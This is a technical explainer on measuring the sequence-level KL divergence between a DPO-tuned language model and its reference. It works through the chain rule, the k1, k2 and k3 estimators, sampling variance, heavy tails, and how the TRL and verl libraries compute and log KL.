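# Estimating the Sequence-Level KL Divergence Between a DPO-Trained Model and Its Reference

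## What is sequence-level KL divergence, and why does a DPO run have to measure it separately?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one that a judge preferred and one that the judge rejected. Training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a separate reward model scores responses that the language model generates during training. Both methods start from an existing model and try to keep the trained model close to it, because a model that drifts too far can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers or produce kinds of text on which the learned reward is unreliable. The standard measure of this drift is the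 Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' distributions over whole responses. DPO has a coefficient, beta (β), meant to limit that divergence, but a DPO run neither computes the divergence nor fixes its value.

### Distributions over whole responses

A language model is a probability distribution over strings of tokens, which are words and word fragments from a fixed vocabulary. At each step, the network takes the prompt and the response so far and outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary and for an end-of-sequence token that stops the response. The probability of a complete response is the product of the conditional probabilities of its tokens, including the end-of-sequence token.

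*A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) proves that transformer language models, the kind people train with DPO, assign all their probability to finite responses. This isn't true of every language model. The paper describes a two-letter model in which the probabilities of all finite strings add up to only one third, because any string that reaches the letter b goes on forever.

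Two such distributions matter here. The policy, written π, is the preference-tuned model. The reference, written π_ref, is the fixed model from which one measures the policy's distance, usually the model as it stood before DPO. For a prompt x and a response y, the log-ratio is

log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x).

With natural logarithms, the KL divergence is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. A log-ratio of 2 nats means the policy is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as the reference to produce the response.

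The sequence-level KL divergence for one prompt is the average log-ratio over responses from the policy:

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · (log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)).

The sum runs over every possible response. The log-ratio is negative for any response that is less likely under the policy than under the reference, but the weighted sum is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It is infinite if the policy can produce a response to which the reference gives zero probability. A published figure is normally an average over a set of prompts, so it depends on those prompts as well as on the two models.

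Nobody can compute the sum exactly for neural language models, so in practice one estimates the divergence from a sample of responses. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, point out that the set of strings is infinite, and that we should not expect neural models to have the efficient exact algorithms known for some very simple models, such as deterministic finite-state automata. Even with a limit on length, there are too many strings to sum over. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^249 strings of exactly 53 tokens, the length of a short summary.

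### The chain rule

The divergence does have a structure that makes it easier to handle. Write h_t for the prompt together with the first t − 1 tokens of the response. Because the probability of a response is a product over tokens, its log-ratio is a sum over tokens:

log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) = Σ_t (log π(y_t|h_t) − log π_ref(y_t|h_t)).

Now average both sides over the policy's responses and look at one position t. Its term depends only on the first t tokens, so the probabilities of all the ways the response might continue add up to one and drop out. Hold the prefix h_t fixed and average over the next token alone. The result is, by definition, the KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at that prefix. Averaging over prefixes and adding up the positions gives the chain rule:

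KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_t E_{h_t∼π} KL(π(·|h_t) ‖ π_ref(·|h_t)).

Here E_{h_t∼π} is the average over prefixes that the policy generates. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) gives the full proof for responses of a given length. The same formula holds for responses of varying length if the end-of-sequence token is counted as an ordinary token and the sum stops after it. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) writes this version as an expected sum up to a random final position.

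Each inner divergence is a sum over the vocabulary that can be computed exactly from the two models' outputs. Only the average over prefixes has to be estimated, using prefixes sampled from the policy. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) adds that the token-level and sequence-level quantities agree only if they use the same next-token probabilities and the same rule for when a response ends.

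### A toy model

A small example with an exact answer will serve throughout. There are two tokens, A and B. At every position, whatever came before, the policy gives them probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and the reference gives them 0.8 and 0.2. Every response is exactly 100 tokens long under both models, so stopping adds nothing to the divergence. The next-token KL is

0.6 · log(0.6/0.8) + 0.4 · log(0.4/0.2) = −0.1726 + 0.2773 = 0.1047 nats.

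With the chain rule, we can compute the sequence-level KL without listing all 2^100 (about 10^30) possible responses. The next-token KL is the same after every prefix, so the sequence-level KL is 100 × 0.1047, or 10.5 nats per response.

The log-ratios of individual responses vary around that figure. Each B adds 0.693 to the log-ratio and each A subtracts 0.288. A response with 40 Bs, the policy's average, has a log-ratio of 10.5. A response with 29 Bs has a log-ratio of −0.3, even though it may well have come from the policy.

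### Reverse and forward KL

KL divergence is not symmetric, so the order of the two models determines whose responses are averaged over. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) follows common usage in this literature, calling KL(π‖π_ref) reverse KL and KL(π_ref‖π) forward KL, where π is the trained model and π_ref is the reference. Measuring reverse KL requires fresh responses from the trained model, while forward KL can be measured with responses from the reference. The chain rule holds in both directions, but the derivation in *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) shows that reverse KL compares next-token distributions on prefixes from the trained model's responses, while forward KL uses prefixes from the reference's responses.

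In the toy model, forward KL is 0.8 · log(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 · log(0.2/0.4) = 0.0915 nats per token, or 9.2 per response. This is close to the reverse KL of 10.5 because the two models are fairly similar, but the gap can be enormous. If training had instead produced a policy that always outputs A, reverse KL would be only log(1/0.8) = 0.22 nats per token, since A is a common token under the reference too. Forward KL would be infinite, since a fifth of the reference's tokens would be impossible under the policy. Reverse KL thus penalizes a policy lightly for no longer producing some of the reference's responses, but heavily for producing responses the reference almost never would. From here on, "sequence-level KL" means reverse KL unless stated otherwise.

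### What the DPO loss contains

Reverse KL is also the divergence in the objective from which Rafailov, Sharma and their co-authors derived DPO. Standard RLHF looks for the policy that maximizes

E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref),

where r is a reward and the average runs over prompts and over the policy's responses. A larger β makes distance more expensive. This problem has an exact solution: the best policy multiplies the reference's probability for each response by exp(r(x,y)/β) and then divides by a normalizing constant Z(x), so that the probabilities add up to one. Z(x) is itself a sum over all responses, which makes the solution useless as a recipe. Turned around, though, it expresses the reward through the policy:

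r(x,y) = β · (log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x).

The first part, β times the log-ratio, is the implicit reward. To connect it with the data, DPO uses the Bradley–Terry model of preference, in which the chance that a judge prefers one response to another is σ(reward difference), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the Z(x) terms cancel. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, the DPO loss is

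−log σ(β · (log-ratio of y_w − log-ratio of y_l)).

Every term in the DPO loss can be computed from stored responses. For each preference pair, training runs both responses through the policy and the reference model, then uses the four resulting log-probabilities to update the policy. Training never generates a response, which was a large part of DPO's appeal. But reverse KL is an average over responses generated by the policy, so training never computes it.

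In the toy model with β = 0.1, a preferred response with 40 Bs has a log-ratio of 10.5, and a rejected one with 35 has a log-ratio of 5.6. The difference of 4.9 gives a loss of 0.48, down from 0.69 when policy and reference were identical. A different policy with both log-ratios lower by 20 would have the same loss, because the difference is unchanged. Under that policy, the probability that the two responses lost has gone to other responses, about which this pair contains no information. Something similar happens in practice. Song and his co-authors cite several groups who saw DPO lower the probability of preferred and rejected responses together.

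### Beta as a setting, KL as an outcome

If DPO recovered the optimal policy exactly, β and the reward would determine the KL. Even an RLHF policy that only maximizes a learned reward with a KL penalty has a bounded KL. The reference is itself a candidate solution with a KL of zero, so the optimized policy's KL penalty cannot exceed its gain in reward over the reference. If rewards lie between −R and R, the policy's reverse KL is therefore at most 2R/β. Song and colleagues prove this bound and show that DPO has no counterpart to it, because DPO's reward is the log-ratio itself, and nothing bounds that ratio outside the data.

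Their construction needs only three responses. Suppose, for example, that the reference gives probability one half to each of two responses and 10^(−20) to a third, which therefore never appears in the preference data, and that judges are indifferent between the first two. A policy with probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 fits those preferences perfectly, because the log-ratios of the first two responses are equal. Its reverse KL is 4.3 nats, all of it due to the third response. In the original construction, the reference gives that response probability zero, so the divergence is infinite. Real networks assign every token some probability, so their divergence is finite but can be large.

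The loss restrains the policy somewhat, at least early in training. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024) expands losses of this family around the starting point into a term that separates the two responses and a squared penalty on how far they have separated. The gradient of the KL has a similar form, but its squared penalty applies to responses from the current policy rather than stored ones. The same paper tracked the loss's penalty and the KL on a summarization task, using a squared-loss relative of DPO. With large β they rose together, the penalty from roughly 0.03 to 3 and the KL from roughly 0.3 to 30. With small β, they tracked each other less closely as the policy moved further from the reference.

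Within one experimental set-up, a larger β usually means a smaller divergence, but β does not determine its size. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters at seven values of β, which they call "KL budgets". These values did not strictly limit the KL. At a fixed β, the KL kept growing during a single pass through the data, and the smallest model ended with much higher KL than the larger ones at the same settings. In the runs with the smallest values of β, quality, measured by win rate, peaked after about a quarter of the data and then fell as the KL kept rising.

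Lowering β can even leave the policy closer to the reference. In *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, Kruzhilov (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with plain stochastic gradient descent at one learning rate. The final KL, estimated from samples and expressed per token, rose from 0.54 at β = 0.01 to 0.83 at β = 0.002, as the usual reading of β would predict, but at β = 0.0005 the policy hardly left the reference. This happens because β also multiplies the gradient, so a very small β makes the updates too weak to move the model. These β values are far below the 0.05 to 5 used in the original DPO experiments, and adaptive optimizers partly mask the effect, so it may seldom appear in ordinary runs. KL also can't be inferred from the loss curve alone, because the loss depends only on the product of β and the difference in log-ratios. Kruzhilov shows runs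 with nearly identical loss curves whose KL differs several-fold.

An RLHF run gets a KL estimate with almost no extra computation, because its penalty uses the log-ratios of responses that the policy has just generated. DPO training also computes log-ratios, but they come from stored responses, so their average is a different quantity. Estimating the KL therefore takes a separate step, which is to generate responses from the policy, compute their log-probabilities under both models, and average the log-ratios. Rafailov and colleagues did this in their sentiment experiments, evaluating the policy's average sequence-level KL on test prompts every 100 training steps.

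## How is it estimated from sampled responses, and how precise is the estimate?

The usual estimate is the average log-ratio over a sample of the policy's responses. Schulman (2020) calls this estimator k1 in *Approximating KL Divergence*. Computing it takes five steps.

1. Draw n prompts at random from the collection that matters for the comparison.
2. For each prompt, sample one or more responses from the policy at temperature 1. Temperature is a number that divides the network's raw scores before they become probabilities, and a value of 1 leaves the probabilities alone. Turn off top-k and top-p sampling, which discard the less likely tokens at each step.
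3. Run the prompt and response through both models and read off the log-probability of every response token, including the end-of-sequence token. Prompt tokens don't count.
4. Subtract the reference's log-probabilities from the policy's and add up the differences. The sum is the response's log-ratio.
5. Average the log-ratios.

*Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) used a protocol of this kind on several preference-tuned models. Responses to 512 prompts were sampled at temperature 1 without top-k or top-p, and each stopped at the end-of-sequence token or at a fixed limit, usually 256 tokens. The chat models and their references received identical token IDs, the integers that stand for tokens. This matters because the same text can often be split into tokens in more than one way, so decoding a response to text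 and tokenizing it again may result in scoring a sequence that the policy never generated.

In the toy model, suppose three sampled responses contain 43, 36 and 44 Bs. Their log-ratios are 13.4, 6.5 and 14.4 nats. The k1 estimate is the average of these, 11.4 nats, while the true KL divergence is 10.5 nats.

### Why k1 is unbiased

Write L(x,y) for the log-ratio of response y to prompt x. For a fixed prompt, the expected log-ratio of one sampled response is

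E[L(x,y)] = Σ_y π(y|x) · L(x,y) = KL(π‖π_ref),

which is just the definition of the divergence. Averaging several responses to the same prompt leaves the expectation unchanged, and averaging over randomly drawn prompts gives the mean KL over the prompt collection. So k1 is unbiased: over many repetitions, its errors cancel out.

The proof requires the KL to be finite and the responses to be sampled from π, the same distribution whose probabilities appear in the log-ratio. If they are sampled from another distribution, the weights in the sum are wrong and the expectation generally doesn't equal the KL. The responses don't have to be independent of one another, because independence affects only the variance, which determines how far a single estimate is likely to fall from the true value.

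### Two sources of variance

Log-ratios vary because prompts differ and because the policy can answer the same prompt in many ways. Let D(x) be the true KL for prompt x, and write the log-ratio of the j-th response to prompt x_i as

L_ij = D(x_i) + e_ij,

where e_ij averages to zero over the responses to that prompt. Call the variance of D(x) across prompts V_prompt, and the average variance of e_ij within a prompt V_response. With K independent responses per prompt, the mean log-ratio for one prompt has variance V_prompt + V_response/K. There is no cross term, because e_ij averages to zero whatever the prompt. Averaging over n independent prompts then gives

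Var(k1) = (V_prompt + V_response/K) / n.

Miller (2024) derives this decomposition for benchmark scores in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, with questions in place of prompts. It applies to any quantity with a finite variance. Extra responses per prompt reduce only the V_response part, so once V_response/K is small compared with V_prompt, sampling more responses to the same prompts barely improves the precision of the estimate.

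Now fix the total number of responses at N = nK. Substituting n = N/K gives

Var(k1) = (K · V_prompt + V_response) / N,

which grows with K whenever prompts differ at all. The best use of a fixed budget is therefore one response each from as many prompts as possible.

The toy model has no prompt variation, so suppose the true KL varies across prompts with a standard deviation of 4 nats. Responses to one prompt still vary as in the toy model, with a standard deviation of 4.8 nats. The table shows three ways to allocate 512 responses. Its last column shows roughly what an analyst would report after treating all 512 log-ratios as independent.

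| Prompts | Responses per prompt | True standard error (nats) | Naive standard error (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 64 | 8 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.43 | 0.27 |

The naive figure hardly changes, although the true error grows fivefold. The remedy is to cluster by prompt. If m_i is the mean log-ratio for prompt i and m is the mean of all the m_i, the standard error is

SE = √( Σ_i (m_i − m)² / (n(n − 1)) ).

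With one response per prompt, this is the ordinary standard error and already includes both sources of variation. If several prompts concern the same document, or are translations of one question, the whole group should be treated as one cluster. The correction can be large. On a reading-comprehension benchmark with many questions per passage, Miller found a clustered standard error about three times the naive one.

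Repeated sampling on a fixed set of prompts also misses the error that comes from the choice of prompts. Wang (2025) makes this point about benchmark accuracy in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, noting that reruns on the same questions measure only the noise from generating different answers. Amini and colleagues report a KL of 6.76 ± 0.16 nats for a small GPT-2 model after DPO. They held 512 prompts fixed and resampled the responses, so the 0.16 likewise includes only response noise. It is the right error for the KL on those 512 prompts, but it is too small for the KL on film-review prompts in general, unless all such prompts have the same divergence.

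Estimating V_prompt and V_response separately requires sampling several responses per prompt. A small pilot with a few responses per prompt is enough to plan a larger run.

### How many responses are enough?

In the toy model, the log-ratios of B and A differ by 0.981, so the variance for one token is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.981² = 0.231. Tokens are independent, so the log-ratio of a 100-token response has a variance of 23.1, or a standard deviation of 4.8 nats around the mean of 10.5. With 512 responses, the standard error is 4.8/√512 = 0.21 nats, and a 95% confidence interval is about ±0.42 nats. Halving that interval requires four times as many responses, and a standard error of 0.1 nats requires about 2,300.

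For a real model, the variance of the log-ratio L is unknown before sampling, but it can be roughly estimated from the KL. The average of π_ref/π, or exp(−L), over the policy's responses is one, because multiplying each ratio by π and summing gives the reference's total probability. (The total is less than one only if the reference can produce responses that the policy can't.) If the log-ratios are normally distributed, their variance must therefore be exactly twice their mean. Their mean is the KL, so for responses to one prompt, the variance should be about twice the KL.

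The toy model's variance of 23.1 is close to twice its KL (20.9). The two values are also close for the GPT-2 model that Re and colleagues trained with DPO to repeat Amini and colleagues' experiment. Its KL was 6.69 nats, which doubles to 13.4, and single responses had a standard deviation of 3.32, which gives a variance of 11.0.

This rule makes small divergences hard to measure in relative terms. Schulman tested k1 on pairs of normal distributions. The standard deviation of one sample was twice the KL when the true KL was 0.5, and 20 times the KL when the true KL was 0.005. Getting a standard error equal to 10% of the KL requires 400 samples in the first case and 40,000 in the second. For the toy model, whose KL is 10.5, it requires about 21.

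Comparing two policies takes more data than measuring one. Miller gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a difference of a given size, and it carries over to KL. To detect a difference of δ nats 80% of the time, with a 5% false-positive rate and one response per prompt from each policy, the number of prompts is

n = 7.85 · (V_difference + V_response,1 + V_response,2) / δ²,

where V_difference is the variance across prompts of the gap between the two policies' true KLs. Running both policies on the same prompts makes V_difference smaller if the prompts on which one policy has moved far tend to be those on which the other has too. Take two policies with the variances assumed in the table and a correlation of 0.8 between their KLs across prompts. Detecting a difference of 1 nat then takes 413 shared prompts, compared with 614 for each policy if the prompts are separate.

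### Negative estimates

k1 can be negative even when the sampling is correct, because single log-ratios can be negative. Each model's probabilities add up to one, so unless the models are identical, the policy must give some responses less probability than the reference does, and those responses have negative log-ratios. They will turn up in samples as long as the policy still produces some of them.

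In the toy model, a response has a negative log-ratio if it contains 29 or fewer Bs, which happens about 1.5% of the time. If responses were 10 tokens long, the log-ratio would have a mean of 1.05 nats and a standard deviation of 1.52, and it would be negative 16.7% of the time. Schulman's description of k1 as negative for half of the samples is nearly true only when the distributions almost coincide. In his examples, the share works out to 48% for a KL of 0.005 and 31% for a KL of 0.5.

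Negative averages quickly become rarer as the number of responses grows. In the toy model, the mean of ten 10-token responses is negative only 1.5% of the time, the same as for one 100-token response, because both depend on 100 independent tokens. Under the rule that the variance is twice the KL, the average of 512 responses has about a 13% chance of being negative if the true KL is 0.005, and less than a 1 in 5,000 chance if it is 0.05. A negative average from several hundred responses is therefore plausibly due to chance only if the policy is still very close to the reference. Otherwise, the more likely cause is an error in the procedure, such as sampling settings that don't match the probabilities in the log-ratio.

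A slightly negative estimate should be reported unchanged, with its standard error, because replacing negative values with zero removes errors in only one direction and so biases the average upward.

### Heavy tails

The identity behind the planning rule also limits how often log-ratios can be very negative. Since exp(−L) averages at most one, the probability that L falls below −c is at most e^(−c). For example, a sampled response has at most a 1 in 148 chance of a log-ratio below −5. No similar bound applies to large positive values. If the policy sometimes produces a response that has almost zero probability under the reference, its log-ratio can be hundreds of nats, and a few such responses can account for much of the KL. As the earlier three-response example showed, the DPO loss doesn't rule this out.

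To see what happens to k1, change the toy model so that one response in a thousand is a garbled string with a log-ratio of 1,000 nats, or 10 nats per token. The other responses are as before. The true KL rises from 10.5 to about 11.5, and the standard deviation of a single response jumps from 4.8 to about 32. An estimate from 512 responses now behaves as follows:

- In 60% of runs, the sample contains no garbled response. The estimate is near 10.5 with a reported standard error of 0.21, so it looks precise but lies more than four standard errors below the truth.
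- In 31% of runs, the sample contains exactly one. The estimate is about 12.4, with a reported standard error of 1.9.
- In the remaining 9%, it contains two or more, and the estimate is at least 14.

The estimator is still unbiased because its errors average out over many runs. But most runs underestimate the KL divergence, and those runs also have the smallest estimated errors.

In principle, the tails can be heavier than this. If the probability of a log-ratio above t falls off like t^(−1.5), the KL is finite but the variance is infinite. The standard error formula is then invalid, and the typical error shrinks like n^(−1/3) instead of n^(−1/2). Re and colleagues rule this out by assuming a finite second moment. For a real network with a limit on response length, every log-ratio is bounded, so the variance is finite, but a few hundred responses may be far too few for the normal approximation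 to work.

It is unclear how often this happens with DPO models. The GPT-2 model of Re and colleagues shows no sign of it, since a heavy right tail would push the variance well above twice the KL, and their variance is below twice the KL. But theirs is a small model writing short film reviews, so the result is weak evidence about a chat model writing long answers.

Three checks on the sampled log-ratios can reveal a heavy tail. The simplest is to plot a histogram. In the original toy model, the histogram has a single hump, with almost all values between 0 and 25, and a garbled response would appear by itself far to the right. Any such response is worth reading, since it may be a real behavior of the policy or the result of a fault, such as giving the reference a wrongly formatted prompt.

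Another check is to calculate what share of the summed log-ratios comes from the largest 1%. In the original toy model, the top five of 512 responses contribute about 2% of the total, but this rises to about 17% when the sample includes one garbled response.

The last check is a bootstrap over prompts, which means drawing n prompts with replacement from the n in the sample, keeping each prompt's responses together, recomputing the average, and repeating this a few thousand times. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average with finite variance and many questions, and in well-behaved cases it reproduces the clustered standard error. It is useful here because it shows the shape of the results. A single garbled response enters a resample zero, one, two or more times, so the bootstrap averages fall into separate humps about 1.9 nats apart. An interval of plus or minus two standard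 errors would summarize them poorly.

Deleting outliers or capping their values gives a steadier average, but that average no longer estimates the KL divergence, because the outliers are part of it. A trimmed average is useful only alongside the full one, to show how much the estimate depends on the tail.

None of these checks can detect a kind of response that never appeared in the sample. If 512 responses include no garbled one, the rate of garbled responses could still be as high as 0.6% at 95% confidence. At that rate, garbled responses with a log-ratio of 1,000 nats each would add almost 6 nats to the true KL.

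## What do the low-variance estimators in RLHF codebases compute?

A k1 estimate needs many responses because single log-ratios scatter widely around the KL, and some are negative. Schulman proposed two alternatives, k2 and k3, which never give a negative value and often scatter much less. Both are now options in open-source RLHF libraries, so anyone who borrows that code to measure a DPO model's KL is likely to encounter them.

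All three estimators start from the ratio r = π_ref/π for something sampled from the policy:

- k1 = −log r
- k2 = ½ (log r)²
- k3 = r − 1 − log r

Schulman's note deals with single draws from simple distributions. A response is a sequence of draws, so r can be the ratio for one token or for the whole response. The choice does not affect k1, because the token log-ratios add up to the response's log-ratio. In the toy model, however, it changes the average of k2 by a factor of more than five and the standard deviation of k3 by a factor of about 3,000.

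### k2: half the squared log-ratio

The idea behind k2 is that every sample should indicate how far apart the two probabilities are, whichever is larger. To see why its average is close to the KL, take any smooth function f with f(1) = 0 and expand the policy's average of f(r) around r = 1:

E[f(r)] ≈ f′(1) · E[r − 1] + ½ f″(1) · E[(r − 1)²].

Let r be the reference model's probability divided by the policy's. Over the policy's samples, r averages one, so the first-order term vanishes when we expand E[f(r)] around r = 1. The KL is E[f(r)] with f(r) = −log r, and the expected value of k2 is E[f(r)] with f(r) = ½(log r)². Both functions have f″(1) = 1, so both expectations equal ½E[(r − 1)²] to second order.

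Schulman puts this in terms of f-divergences, a family of distances of the form E[f(r)] with f convex, which all have the same shape, up to a constant factor, when two distributions nearly coincide. (Strictly speaking, ½(log r)² is convex only up to r = e, but the approximation depends only on its behavior near 1.)

Further away, the approximation breaks down. Writing L for the log-ratio, as before, the average of L² is its variance plus its squared mean, so

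E[k2] = ½ (Var(L) + KL²).

If the log-ratios are normally distributed, Var(L) is twice the KL, and the average of k2 is KL + ½KL². The relative error is half the KL, which is 0.25% for a KL of 0.005 nats and 25% for a KL of 0.5 nats. For a KL of 10 nats, k2 would average 60.

### k3: k1 plus a correction that averages zero

A standard way to reduce the variance of an estimator is to add a control variate, a quantity with a known mean of zero that tends to be low when the estimator is high. Here r − 1 is such a quantity. When the policy strongly favors a sample, k1 is high and r is small. For any constant λ,

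k1 + λ(r − 1)

therefore has the same expectation as k1, which is the KL. Schulman sets λ = 1, which gives k3. Since the curve log r lies below its tangent line r − 1 everywhere except at r = 1, where they touch, k3 is the vertical gap between the two and is never negative.

Schulman notes that the λ with the smallest variance depends on both distributions and is hard to calculate. It does have an informative form, though. The covariance of r and L is E[rL] − E[r]E[L]. Multiplying by r turns an average over the policy into an average over the reference, so E[rL] is minus the forward KL, while E[r]E[L] is the reverse KL. If S is the sum of the two divergences, the covariance is −S, and therefore

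Var(k3) = Var(k1) + Var(r) − 2S,

and the best λ is S/Var(r). Setting λ = 1 reduces the variance only if Var(r) is less than 2S. When the distributions are close, Var(r) is about equal to S and λ = 1 is nearly ideal. As they move apart, Var(r) can grow exponentially while S grows slowly.

Schulman tested the three estimators on ten million samples from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, measuring its KL from the same distribution shifted by 0.1 or by 1. The table gives each estimator's bias and single-sample standard deviation, both divided by the true KL.

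| Estimator | Bias, KL = 0.005 | Standard deviation, KL = 0.005 | Bias, KL = 0.5 | Standard deviation, KL = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| k2 | 0.002 | 1.42 | 0.25 | 1.73 |
| k3 | 0 | 1.42 | 0 | 1.7 |

At the smaller KL, k3 reaches a standard error of 10% with about 200 samples instead of 40,000. At the larger KL, it needs about 290 samples instead of 400 for the same precision. Schulman concluded that k3 "appears to be a strictly better estimator" than k2, since it is unbiased and has no more variance.

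Neither of Schulman's tests uses a large enough KL for k3 to have higher variance than k1. For these shifted normal distributions, the variance of k3 is e^(2·KL) − 1 − 2·KL, and the variance of k1 is 2·KL. The two are equal at a KL of about 0.63 nats, just above the KL in Schulman's larger test, and k1 has lower variance beyond that point. The toy model's next-token KL of 0.105 is well below this threshold, but its sequence-level KL of 10.5 is far above it.

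### Token by token, or once for the whole response

Write r_t for the ratio π_ref(y_t|h_t)/π(y_t|h_t) at position t. Applying k3 to each token and summing gives

Σ_t (r_t − 1 − log r_t).

The ratio for the whole response is the product of the r_t, so applying k3 once gives

(r_1 · r_2 · … · r_T) − 1 − Σ_t log r_t.

The two formulas have the same logarithmic part and differ only in the correction, which is a sum of small terms in the first and a product of all the ratios in the second.

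The summed version is unbiased for the sequence-level KL, and the proof needs only the chain rule. Fix a prefix h_t and average r_t over the policy's next token v:

Σ_v π(v|h_t) · π_ref(v|h_t)/π(v|h_t) = Σ_v π_ref(v|h_t) = 1.

After every prefix, r_t − 1 averages zero, so each term of the sum has the same expectation as −log r_t, namely the next-token KL. By the chain rule, these next-token KLs, averaged over the policy's prefixes, add up to the sequence-level KL. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) proves the same result. The argument holds only if the policy gives some probability to every token the reference can produce, which an ordinary network does unless top-k or top-p sampling removes tokens.

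In the toy model, every A contributes 0.046 to per-token k3 and every B contributes 0.193. For the three responses sampled earlier, with 43, 36 and 44 Bs, the sums are 10.9, 9.9 and 11.1 nats. Their average is 10.6, closer to the true 10.5 than k1's 11.4. Over all possible responses, the estimators behave as follows:

| Estimator | Mean, per token and summed | Standard deviation, per token and summed | Mean, whole response | Standard deviation, whole response |
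|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 10.5 | 4.8 | 10.5 | 4.8 |
| k2 | 12.1 | 0.97 | 66.3 | 53 |
| k3 | 10.5 | 0.72 | 10.5 | about 2,200 |

Matching the precision of k1 on 512 responses takes only 12 responses with per-token k3, but more than 100 million with whole-response k3. This is consistent with the formula for the best λ, which gives 1.18 for a single token, close to Schulman's 1, but about 0.000004 for the whole response, effectively removing the correction.

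The 12 responses are a best case for two reasons. First, k3 does not reduce the variance that comes from differences between prompts. If the true KL varies across prompts with a standard deviation of 4 nats, as in the earlier table of sampling plans, 512 prompts with one response each give a standard error of 0.28 with k1 and 0.18 with per-token k3. Second, the toy model's next-token KL is the same after every prefix. In a real model it depends on the text so far, and some responses contain more positions where it is high. This variation would remain even if exact next-token KLs replaced the sampled terms, as Amini and colleagues tried with a DPO-tuned GPT-2.

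k3 also does little to reduce the heavy right tail. The garbled response from the earlier example, which adds 1,000 nats to k1, adds about 900 to per-token k3.

### Why whole-response k3 usually reads low

A standard deviation of 2,200 suggests an estimate that jumps around wildly. In practice it rarely does, which makes the problem harder to notice. For a typical toy response with 40 Bs, r is about 0.00003, so k3 is 10.5 − 1, or 9.5 nats. Averaged over any sample,

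mean k3 = mean k1 − 1 + mean r.

If almost every r in the sample is near zero, the estimate is k1 minus one nat. It can't be more than one nat below k1, because r is never negative.

The ratios still have a true mean of one, but most of that mean comes from responses typical of the reference, with about 20 Bs, which the policy almost never produces. Responses with 20 or fewer Bs contribute more than half of the mean and turn up about once in 61,000 draws. About 88% of samples of 512 contain no response with fewer than 24 Bs. In those samples r averages about 0.2, so the k3 estimate is about 0.8 nats below k1 on the same responses. About one sample in 120 contains a response with 20 or fewer Bs, which adds at least 18 nats to the k3 estimate.

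As with the garbled responses, the estimated standard error is misleading. When r is near zero in every sampled response, whole-response k3 varies as much as k1 does, and its standard error looks ordinary. With a larger KL, no practical sample would contain the rare responses, and the estimate would be too low by almost exactly one nat, which is a small error for a KL of 50 but a serious one for a KL of 3.

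### Per-token k3 can fail in the same way

The same problem can occur at a single position if training has suppressed a token that the reference often produces. Suppose the reference gives two tokens probability 0.5 each, while the policy gives them 0.001 and 0.999. The next-token KL is 0.69 nats. The policy picks the common token in 999 draws out of 1,000, and k1 is then 0.69 while k3 is 0.19. When it picks the rare token, k1 is −6.2 and k3 is 493. Both estimators are unbiased, but k3 nearly always underestimates the KL, and its standard deviation is 15.6, compared with 0.22 for k1.

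DPO lowers the probability of rejected responses relative to preferred ones, so positions like this are plausible in a DPO model. It is unclear how much they contribute to the total in practice.

Computing both estimators on the same responses provides a useful check and takes little extra compute, because they use the same log-probabilities. The difference, per-token k3 minus k1, is Σ_t (r_t − 1), which should average zero. If k3 is below k1 by many standard errors of that difference, the sample has probably missed some rare tokens with very large ratios, or the tokens came from a sampler other than the policy being scored. If a few enormous ratios push k3 far above k1, k1 is the safer figure to report.

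### What the libraries compute and log

The libraries mostly apply these formulas to each token, but they use the results differently, and some of the "KL" figures they log don't involve the reference model. Most of this code is written for two reinforcement-learning algorithms, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several responses to the same prompt.

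For Hugging Face's training library, TRL, *PPO Trainer* documents k1 as the default estimator for the KL penalty and k3 as an option. Users can't select k2, which the trainer uses only for logging. The trainer logs the mean KL between the current policy and the reference as `objective/kl`. It also logs `objective/non_score_reward`, which is β times the per-token KLs summed over each response, so dividing its absolute value by β gives a KL per response. A third metric, `policy/approxkl_avg`, compares consecutive versions of the policy during training, so it can stay tiny while the policy moves far from the reference in many small steps.

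For GRPO, Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* lists a metric named `kl`, the average KL between the model and the reference on the generated responses. TRL's GRPO loss sums the KL terms of all responses in a group and divides by their total number of tokens. The toy model's 10.5 nats per response would appear in this loss as 0.105 nats per token.

In the open-source library verl, the function `kl_penalty` returns one value per token, and the code that calls it sums or averages these values. Besides k1, k2 and k3, the function offers the absolute log-ratio, called `abs`. The absolute log-ratio does not estimate the KL; in the toy model, it would average 45 nats per response.

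The k3 option in verl also restricts the log-ratio to between −20 and 20 and caps the resulting k3 value at 10. The cap applies when the reference gives a sampled token more than about 13.6 times the probability that the policy gives it. In the example of the suppressed token, it reduces the rare value of 493 to 10, which lowers the average from 0.69 to 0.20. The cap steadies training but biases a measurement downward. Like TRL, verl logs a figure that is easy to misread. In its loss for REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, `actor/ppo_kl` is a token average comparing the current policy with the one that generated the responses.

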